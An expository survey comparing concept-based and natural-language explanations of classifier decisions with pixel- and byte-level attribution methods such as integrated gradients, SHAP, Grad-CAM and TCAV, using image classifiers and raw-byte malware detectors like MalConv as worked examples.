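# Concept-based and natural-language explanations of classifier decisions compared with pixel- and byte-level attributions

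## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "zebra" or "horse", or a program file "malware" or "benign". Most classifiers of images and raw files are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules a programmer wrote, so a person can read the answer but not the reason for it. An explanation of a decision is an account of why the classifier gave that answer and not another. Doctors and security analysts want explanations to help them judge whether to rely on an answer, and engineers want them to help find faults. The three main forms of explanation are marks on the input, named higher-level properties, and sentences in ordinary language.

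### From input to answer

A neural network starts from its input elements. For a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, these are 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue values). The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the sum is -2.0, a function called the sigmoid turns it into about 0.12, and the neuron passes 0.12 to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list of numbers its neurons produce for a given input.

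*Concept-based explanations*, a set of lecture slides by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), presents the conventional picture of an image network, in which the first layer detects edges, the next layers detect parts, and the highest layers detect objects. This picture is rough, but it is why people look for recognisable properties inside the network.

The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. If *h*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, its probability is exp(*h*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*h*ⱼ) over all classes *j*. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 9 for "zebra", 6 for "horse" and 2 for "okapi". The probabilities are then about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%. If the "horse" logit drops to 3, the probability of "zebra" rises to about 99.7%, although its logit is still 9. This is one reason many explanation methods explain the logit rather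 than the probability.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a zebra to argue for explanations in terms of concepts. A Windows program file is a harder case. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) describes MalConv, a detector that takes in the raw bytes of an entire file, around two million of them. A higher pixel value always means more light, but the same byte value can be a letter in a message, part of an instruction or a dot in an icon. MalConv therefore first replaces each byte with a short list of numbers learned in training. Then 128 filters scan the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurred in the file, and the final layers use those 128 responses to classify the file.

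Researchers are still developing detectors of this type. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on raw bytes and reached 98.35% accuracy, compared with 95.71% for MalConv. Their model still raised false alarms on 1.94% of benign files, and each one may take up an analyst's time. Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterising a single program file can take more than ten hours.

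### Pixels and bytes, concepts, sentences

An attribution gives each input element a score for how much it moved the classifier's output. Laying these scores over the zebra photograph produces a heatmap, whose bright area might cover the animal's flank. For the program file, Raff and colleagues marked the 500-byte region that produced each MalConv filter's strongest response, at most 128 regions per file. Across 224 files, between 58% and 61% of the marked regions were in the header, which Windows uses to locate the rest of the file's contents.

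A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name. A concept explanation of the zebra decision would report how much "striped" raised the zebra logit. For the program file, the concept might be "contacts a control server", where a control server is a machine that an attacker uses to send orders to infected computers. Concept explanations can also help explain mistakes. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the example of a network that labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian", where the concept "spotted" supplied more than half of the dalmatian logit.

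A natural-language explanation is free text, such as "This is a zebra because it has black and white stripes over its whole body." *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) presents a working system that writes such explanations for malware analysis. A set of decision-tree classifiers first decides whether a program is malicious. Software then compiles a summary of what the program did when it ran, such as the processes it started, the files it wrote and the network addresses it contacted. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives this summary with the verdict and its confidence score, and writes a short report with the three most suspicious behaviours. The language model plays no part in the classification, and its inputs don't include how much each behaviour changed the score.

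### One decision or a whole class

All of these examples are local explanations, which concern one photograph or one file. A global explanation concerns a class or the whole classifier, as in "stripes generally raise the score for zebra". Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heatmaps of cats, one of which has brighter ears. The heatmaps don't show how much ears matter for the class "cat", and a person who wants to find out has to check the pictures one at a time.

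Averaging attributions over many files is one way to get from explanations of single decisions to a description of a classifier's overall behaviour. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, computed byte attributions for 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs and added them up by region of the file. For the classifier MalConv, a little over half of the attribution fell on the program's code. On harmless files, a further quarter fell on "slack" bytes, unused space that the compiler leaves between sections. The sample is small, but a single file could not have shown this pattern.

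Inferring the reasons for a single decision from a global explanation is riskier than the reverse. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that global methods show which concepts a network has learned to detect, but not which of them it used for a given input. For example, stripes might raise the zebra logit in nine out of ten zebra photographs, but not in the one being explained.

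### Faithful, plausible, useful

People use "good explanation" for at least three properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction standard in research on text classifiers and complained that many papers blur it. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task, such as catching the classifier's errors. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this property utility and treats it as a separate dimension of quality. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

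The complete record of every multiplication the network performed on the zebra photograph is as faithful as an account can be, but it persuades no one and helps with no ordinary task. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) observe in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have this record for any network they can run, and that nobody considers it enough for understanding.

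An explanation can sound plausible but give a false reason for the classifier's decision. Many software makers pack their programs, compressing or encrypting the contents until the program runs, and malware authors do the same to hide their code. A detector might therefore flag a harmless installer purely because it is packed. Given that verdict and a list of the installer's actions, a language model might write that the program creates system files, changes settings and opens a network connection, which is typical of a trojan. The installer did all of these things, but they aren't why the detector flagged it, and an analyst who believes the explanation will quarantine a harmless program.

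The installer is invented, but the detector's fault is realistic. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined the features a malware classifier seemed to rely on most and judged that 85–90% of them were traces of packing, file metadata or string fragments, with no bearing on malicious behaviour. They identified those features by fitting a decision tree to imitate the classifier, so the figure's accuracy depends on how closely the tree matches it. Even with a generous allowance for error, a true description of what a program does may often miss why the classifier flagged it.

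An explanation can be useful without being faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlighted punctuation has nothing to do with the classifier's computation, and no user finds it convincing. It helps because unconvincing highlights lead users to distrust the classifier's wrong answers.

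Confusing these properties can make a sound explanation look broken. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) criticises CFGExplainer, a tool that highlights the parts of a program that mattered to a classifier, because it highlights harmless compiler residue when that residue causes the classifier to make a mistake. This doesn't help an analyst find the malicious code, but it correctly explains the classifier's decision, which is what an engineer trying to repair the classifier would want.

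### Built in or added afterwards

Some explanations come from a separate method applied to a classifier after training, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. Others are part of the classifier's design. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts such as "striped" and then predicts the class from those predictions. Kim and colleagues grant that building explanations into the classifier is simpler, but note that anyone who already has a classifier that performs well would have to replace it.

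Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes. A completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users rarely know where. An explanation can also match a classifier's predictions while misstating how the classifier makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model does not use race.

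Jacovi and Goldberg accept the worry about added explanations, but they argue that the claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. They cite attention weights, numbers inside a text network that set how much each word contributes at a given step. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. The caution seems right, and it also applies to concept bottlenecks, where a unit labeled "striped" may carry information other than stripes.

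### The argument for concepts

Kim and colleagues argue for concept-based explanations by treating explanation as translation between two spaces. They describe the state of a classifier as a point in a space *E*ₘ, whose axes are things like pixel values and neuron activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An explanation is a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ. On this view a heatmap is incomplete, because it shows the importance of pixels and leaves the viewer to translate them into concepts.

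In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a heatmap for the class "Northern Flicker" highlights the head of a photographed bird, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The viewer cannot tell from the heatmap whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how important the head was compared with the dotted plumage. When Achtibat and colleagues separated the contributions by concept, the dotted texture was the most relevant feature.

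Kim and colleagues allow *g* to leave parts of *E*ₘ unexplained, and it can never cover every concept people have. They propose a simple linear form for *g*, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. Their method, TCAV, finds this direction from example pictures that a user supplies.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can tell from a heatmap what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, sometimes the wrong one. They then removed the captions and checked whether accuracy held up, which showed whether a network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the image and the caption had each been. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as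 often when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against reading such maps by eye, at least for the two heatmap methods tested. It is weaker evidence for concept explanations, because the workers never saw one, and Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the known answer themselves.

Later work gives less reason for optimism about translating between machine and human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which studies the chess program AlphaZero, treats the two as sets that overlap only in part. Some of what the machine represents therefore has no human counterpart. Hewitt and colleagues, Kim among them, expect differences even within the overlap. Their example is a single neuron that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar word invites people to assume that the neuron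 measures what they mean by sentiment, when it may differ from that in systematic ways. A concept's name can therefore make an explanation seem more plausible than the underlying measurement justifies.

### Two claims

Two separate claims support explaining a classifier's decisions with concepts and words instead of pixels and bytes. The first is that people can act on these explanations more easily. An analyst who reads "contacts a control server" knows to block an address, but can't tell what to do next from a marked stretch of bytes. The second is that these explanations are truer to what the classifier computed. There is a reasonable case for this too, since a heatmap combines many internal processes in one picture and a concept method can separate them. But every translation into concepts or words can introduce errors, and a sentence written by a second model may have no connection to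 the classifier's internals.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the classifier, like the highlighted punctuation marks, or faithful without being useful, like the full record of the computation. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that better performance by users is no sign of faithfulness, because any explanation that merely looks more convincing when the classifier is right will improve performance. They also rule out asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone able to tell would not need the explanation. If analysts work faster with written reports, that is evidence that the reports are useful, but not that they are faithful. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the classifier, for example by removing a concept from its activations and measuring how much the logit changes.

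## What do pixel- and byte-level attributions show?

The case for concept-based and natural-language explanations rests largely on criticisms of attributions, so it matters what attributions measure. The common methods define an input element's effect on the output differently, and they can give different scores for the same decision.

### The plain gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For each input element, it is the rate at which the class's logit would change if that element increased slightly. Standard software computes it for all the elements in a single backward pass through the network. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum, each input contributes exactly its value times its weight. A network has no such fixed weights, but its gradient acts like these weights near a given input, so researchers often multiply the gradient by the input value and use the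 product as the attribution.

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives *x* no credit, although it is the only input. A classifier's score for "zebra" may level off in the same way, so that slightly fainter stripes would not change it even though the stripes decided the answer.

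### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up the gradient along the whole way from a starting input to the actual one. The starting input is called the baseline, and it stands for the absence of information. For photographs they use a black image. With input *x* and baseline *x*′, the attribution of element *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

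For *F* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients uses the path (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for *x*₁ is *x*₂, which is 3α along the path. Its integral is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 3. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2α, its integral is 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The two attributions sum to 6, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This always holds for integrated gradients and is called completeness. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input would instead give 6 to each variable, for a total of twice the output.

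In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check that it does.

The attributions depend on the baseline. If it is (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), the output there is still 0, but *x*₂ no longer changes along the path, so *x*₁ gets all 6 and *x*₂ gets nothing. Both results are correctly calculated, but (0, 0) compares the input with having neither value, while (0, 3) compares it with already having the 3. In a photograph, a pixel that equals its baseline gets zero attribution whatever the network does with it, so with a black baseline the blackest parts of a zebra's stripes always get zero attribution.

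### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on them. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the output changes when each one arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. For *x*₁*x*₂ at (2, 3), whichever input arrives first adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and whichever arrives last adds 6. Each comes last in half the orders, so each gets 3. In general, with *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) for the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present,

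φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in this example, but they don't always. Consider the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the full credit of 1 to *x*₁ because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, their own method, on other grounds, but concede that choosing between these two answers is partly a matter of taste.

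Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for more. But the proof doesn't specify *v*, the function that gives the model's output when only some inputs are present. A network can't run on a photograph with a pixel missing, so something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output over inputs that share the values in *S*. To make this easier to compute, they often assume that the inputs are independent and fill the gaps with values from other examples. An exact answer also requires an output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs. Their Kernel SHAP instead estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample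 of subsets. But files for raw-byte detectors can exceed several million bytes, as Eljamal and Hendawi note, so approximations for them have to be drastic.

How the gaps are filled can change the result. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, studied detectors that use measurements extracted from a file, such as the frequency of each byte value, instead of raw bytes. Filling gaps with values from other files creates combinations that no real program would show, and a detector's output on those may mean little. Averaging only over files that match the known values avoids this problem but lets measurements the detector never uses receive credit. Suppose a detector uses only a file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look, and the data include a second measurement that determines the entropy. Knowing either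 fixes the output, so each gets half the credit. If *m* measurements, including entropy itself, each determine the entropy, then entropy gets only 1/*m* of the credit.

Mohseni and colleagues tested this by adding exact copies of 20 features. The original features lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the predicted half, and the detector's performance didn't change. The experiment is less conclusive than the proof because the detector's decision trees may have used some of the copies, in which case attribution to those copies would be correct.

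### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, a common type for images, keep a rough layout of the picture until late in the computation. A late layer consists of many small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines these grids into a heatmap for a chosen class. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class's logit over all positions in that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only evidence for the class. For two of the networks used in the paper, the heatmap is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

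The coarse map's advantage is that it clearly depends on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while finer pixel-level maps from older gradient methods looked almost the same for both. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. When they multiplied it by one of the finer maps, the cat's stripes and pointed ears stood out.

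Attribution methods conflict, as one would expect given how many choices they involve. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They also discuss methods that fail basic sanity checks. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline and other settings along with the heatmap.

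### What changes with bytes

These methods suit photographs fairly well. A pixel value is an intensity, so a small increase makes the pixel slightly brighter, and black is a passable stand-in for absence. Byte values have no meaningful small changes and no similar stand-in for absence. In text, 101 is the letter "e" and 102 is "f", but there is no letter in between, and a detector has to treat the 256 values as unordered categories.

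For this reason the gradient can be computed only with respect to the embedding, the learned list of numbers that MalConv puts in the byte's place. MalConv's embeddings have eight numbers, so the method produces eight scores per byte, which then have to be combined. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) averaged them in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*. Coull and Gardner (2019), whose network uses ten numbers per byte, summed them in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*. Averaging and summing differ only in scale, and both allow positive and negative scores to cancel. With integrated gradients, the path from the baseline to the real file also passes through blends of embeddings that correspond to no byte, so part of each score comes from the network's behaviour on files that can't exist.

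A byte's attribution score is also hard to interpret alone, because the byte's meaning depends on its position and its neighbours. For example, a zero byte may encode a processor register or be part of an unset checksum.

Demetrio and colleagues considered two baselines for MalConv, a file of zero bytes and an empty file. MalConv receives an empty file as a long run of a special padding value, 256, which no real byte can have. They chose the empty file because the file of zeros already drew a malware score of 20%, so it was not neutral. Another reason to avoid a baseline of zeros is that, under the formula, every zero byte in the real file would get zero attribution, so a blank checksum could never receive credit.

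An empty file also has a drawback as a baseline. The attributions show why the suspicious file scored higher than a file with no content, but an analyst is more likely to wonder why it scored higher than an ordinary harmless program.

### What the maps found in malware detectors

A Windows program begins with several headers. The first, the DOS header, is kept for compatibility with MS-DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. The COFF header and the "optional" header follow it and contain the information Windows needs to load the program. The compiled code usually comes later in the file, in a section named .text.

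Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that takes the first megabyte of a file as input. The highest scores were near the start. When they added up the scores by region, the code had a large share, but the COFF and optional headers had more. This result is weaker than the claim in their introduction that MalConv almost ignores the data and code sections. Bytes in the DOS header also received scores, some towards "malware" and some towards "benign". Modern Windows uses only two values in that header, and they point out that the other bytes are the same in every Windows program, so those bytes can't help separate malicious programs from harmless ones.

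Integrated gradients assigns zero to any input that doesn't affect the network's output, so MalConv's output must depend on those shared bytes at some point on the path from the empty file to the real one. That dependence doesn't mean the bytes explain why one program scored higher than another. Some of their attribution probably comes from the choice of baseline, since every real program contains them and an empty file doesn't.

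Six years later, Perasso and colleagues used the same baseline on their 420 files. Besides the half share for code, they found that the DOS header received about 5% of MalConv's attribution on harmless files and 7% on malicious ones, a lot for a region usually no more than a few hundred bytes long. A deeper network, of the design that Coull and Gardner had studied, looked worse on harmless files, with 41% of its attribution on slack bytes and 48% on code. Perasso and colleagues didn't measure the COFF and optional headers separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether those headers outweigh the code. They also acknowledge that their totals favour large regions.

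Coull and Gardner viewed byte-based detection more favourably. They trained versions of their network on up to 15.6 million files and explained its decisions with GradientSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with SHAP and uses many real files instead of a single baseline. These files were drawn from a set of 4,000 programs, half of them malware. To make the results readable, they merged neighbouring bytes with scores of the same sign into segments and summed the scores in each.

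One of the files they explained was the WannaCry worm, which spread ransomware around the world in 2017. The segments that counted most towards "malware" included a checksum set to zero, the missing entry for a digital signature, and the function tables of a second program hidden inside the file. These are sensible clues, and specialists use many of them when designing detectors by hand. In a version of the classifier trained with stronger measures against overfitting, a non-zero checksum counted towards "benign".

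Several of the strongest "benign" segments fell on the Rich header, a block that Microsoft's linker (the tool that assembles compiled code into a finished program) writes in encrypted form. This puzzled Coull and Gardner at first, because the block's contents look random and should not help a network classify files. They believe the network had learned to detect whether the block was present, which would be informative because a fair amount of malware is built with other companies' tools.

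Coull and Gardner attribute the contrast with MalConv to their network's greater depth and larger training set. They may be right, but the baseline also differs. When the baseline consists of real programs, a byte that is identical in all of them receives no attribution, and this alone would remove the shared DOS bytes from the map.

### Where, not what

The checksum and the signature entry are both in the optional header, one of the regions that Demetrio and colleagues considered misleading. A high total attribution for that region could come from a detector that detects missing signatures or from one that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. The main criticism of attributions is that they show where the important elements of the input are, but not how the classifier used them.

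In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute", so it can hardly explain why the network chose the husky. Achtibat and colleagues studied a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60 all highlight the eyes. Their concept method linked the child's estimate to large irises, the young adult's to more visible white of the eye, and the oldest person's to wrinkles.

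Sharper heatmaps would still not show whether a classifier uses inputs jointly or separately. The functions *x*₁*x*₂ and 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ both equal 6 at the input (2, 3), and integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) attributes 3 to each input in both cases. Yet if *x*₁ drops to 0, the product falls to 0 and the sum only to 3. A detector that flags a file only when two clues occur together can therefore get the same attributions as one that counts each clue separately. Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients, their method, doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

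Still, location is sometimes all a person needs. Even without knowing what a detector computes from slack bytes, a person can see that unused space is a poor reason to call a program harmless. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar fault in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They also found a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules, after noticing that atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions. Location can be more informative in program files than in photographs, because many positions in a header have a fixed meaning that someone who knows the format can look up.

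But that person needs to know a lot. Coull and Gardner used one tool to parse the files and another to disassemble the bytes into processor instructions. They also had to know that malware often has a wrong checksum and which linkers malware authors favour. Because malware authors often rename or remove the .text section, Perasso and colleagues counted the first section marked as executable as the code. Coull and Gardner knew the exact location of the Rich header but still had to infer what the network was detecting there.

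Interpreting attributions still takes expertise when the file is drawn as an image. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) describes images that show the entropy or type of each stretch of bytes, laid out along a winding curve that keeps neighbouring bytes close together. *Through the Static* (2025) explains classifiers of malware images with HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. According to *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026), HiResCAM skips averaging gradients so that it is more faithful. For one malware family, two networks relied mainly on the upper part of the image and a third on other areas. For another family, the researchers had to go back to the original file to identify which sections the bright areas covered.

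Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting* that methods borrowed from images and text need heavy adaptation for security data. They distinguish low-level explanations, which name characteristics of a file (such as a blank checksum), from high-level ones, which name malicious activities (such as encrypting a victim's documents). With enough work, a specialist can identify the checksum from byte scores, but the checksum doesn't show what the program does when it runs.

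## How can a decision be explained with concepts that a person defines?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the best-known way to test how a concept chosen by the user affects a trained classifier's output. The user defines the concept by supplying example pictures, and might then test whether "striped" tends to raise the zebra logit. The classifier needs no retraining, and "striped" need not have been one of its training labels.

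### From example pictures to a score

To define a concept such as "striped", the user collects pictures that show it, such as striped fabrics and fences, and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search. The user runs both sets through the network and records each picture's activation at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Moving an activation along this vector makes it more like the activations of striped pictures.

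The next step is to find out whether such a move would change the zebra logit. Let *h* be the logit as a function of the layer's activation, and let *v* be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept, for an image *x*, is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h* · *v*

where the gradient ∇*h* is taken with respect to the activation rather than the pixels. Suppose the layer has just three neurons, the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1, 0.5) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. A small step of length 0.01 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.004.

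TCAV repeats this for many images of the class and reports the share for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 8 out of 10 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 usually means the concept tends to lower the logit.

The score discards the size of *S*, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect gets a score of 1. *S* also measures how the logit would change if the image became slightly more striped, not how much its existing stripes contributed. Like the plain gradient for pixels, *S* can be zero if the logit has already levelled off. Visual-TCAV, the method that traced the "dalmatian" mistake to "spotted", deals with this by combining CAVs with integrated gradients.

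The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivities show whether the logit depends on that concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate in every layer of an image network, while objects became easier to separate in later layers.

### Ruling out meaningless vectors

A linear classifier trained to separate two random sets of pictures also produces a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test removed "dotted" despite its high score for zebras.

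*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures. Either test can show that a direction matters more consistently than a random one, but not that it represents the concept it is labelled with.

Kim and colleagues checked whether CAVs were meaningful by sorting pictures by how closely their activations matched a CAV. The stripe pictures that best matched the "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up business clothing. That association is reasonable, but it shows that a CAV can contain much more than its label. In the TCAV results, "red" mattered for fire engines, "arms" for dumbbells and "female" for aprons. The last result points to a bias in the network, because nobody had trained it to recognise gender.

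### The caption experiment

Few tests of an explanation method have a known right answer. Kim and colleagues built one that does, using the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on data with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab picture had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could classify the clean pictures from their captions alone, but the noisier the captions, the more it had to rely on the object.

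Kim and colleagues made one CAV for each class's images and another for its captions, using captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. They used the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth for how much the networks relied on the image. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption at every level of caption noise, and the image concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

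This is good evidence that TCAV can recover what a network uses when the two candidates are very different. The ground truth is rough, though, because high accuracy without captions shows only that the object is enough for a correct answer. The network may still have used the captions when they were there.

The online workers did only slightly better than guessing when they read the heatmaps. Each worker judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, in six tasks that covered the three classes and two heatmap methods, one of them integrated gradients. Each task showed four pictures. For cabs with perfectly reliable captions, workers rated the caption as more important than the image, although the network relied more on the image. The two heatmap methods never both led to the right answer.

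The workers never saw a TCAV score, so their failure with heatmaps doesn't show that people do better with concepts. Adding up the attributions inside and outside the caption would have produced a number from the heatmaps to compare with the TCAV score. A second group of workers shown the TCAV scores would probably have done very well, but only because comparing the two scores answers the question. We would learn little from that about harder tasks, such as noticing when a classifier is wrong.

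### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can threaten sight. The classifier grades photographs of the back of the eye from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on visible signs, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment, so these were natural concepts to test.

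For level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated sign had a low score. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, another aneurysm concept that is more typical of level 2. This result fits the classifier's errors, since it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

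A heatmap would probably not have prompted such a specific suggestion, and the case is a fair example of how an expert might act on a concept. But it involves only one doctor, and Kim and colleagues did not change the classifier to test whether the errors went away. The network may also not distinguish HMA well from microaneurysms, in which case the HMA score partly reflects microaneurysms.

*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) again applies TCAV to this disease, using 20 sets of counterexamples for each concept and t-tests to guard against chance results.

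### Scores that change from run to run

Each run draws new random examples to compute a concept activation vector (CAV), so results can differ between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so can't tell whether the concept supports the class. They prove that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models were consistent with this result.

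However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling even as the CAV became steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is at or near zero. A sensitivity of 0.01 counts fully toward the score and one of −0.01 doesn't count at all, so a tiny change in the CAV can change whether an image counts. They recommend dividing the random examples among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores. With *s* independent runs, the variance of the average is 1/*s* of the variance of a single run. For someone who needs a steady CAV rather than a steady score, they recommend using as many examples as possible in a single run.

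*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how each image's vote is calculated. In one version, the vote is Φ(*S*/τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of *S* when the CAV is re-estimated from new examples. The photograph with *S* = 0.4 gets a vote of about 0.98 if τ is 0.2, but only 0.69 if τ is 0.8. With τ at 0.2, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 give votes of 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0. If the errors in *S* follow a normal distribution and the user has no prior expectation about the concept, the vote is the probability that the concept's true effect on that image is positive.

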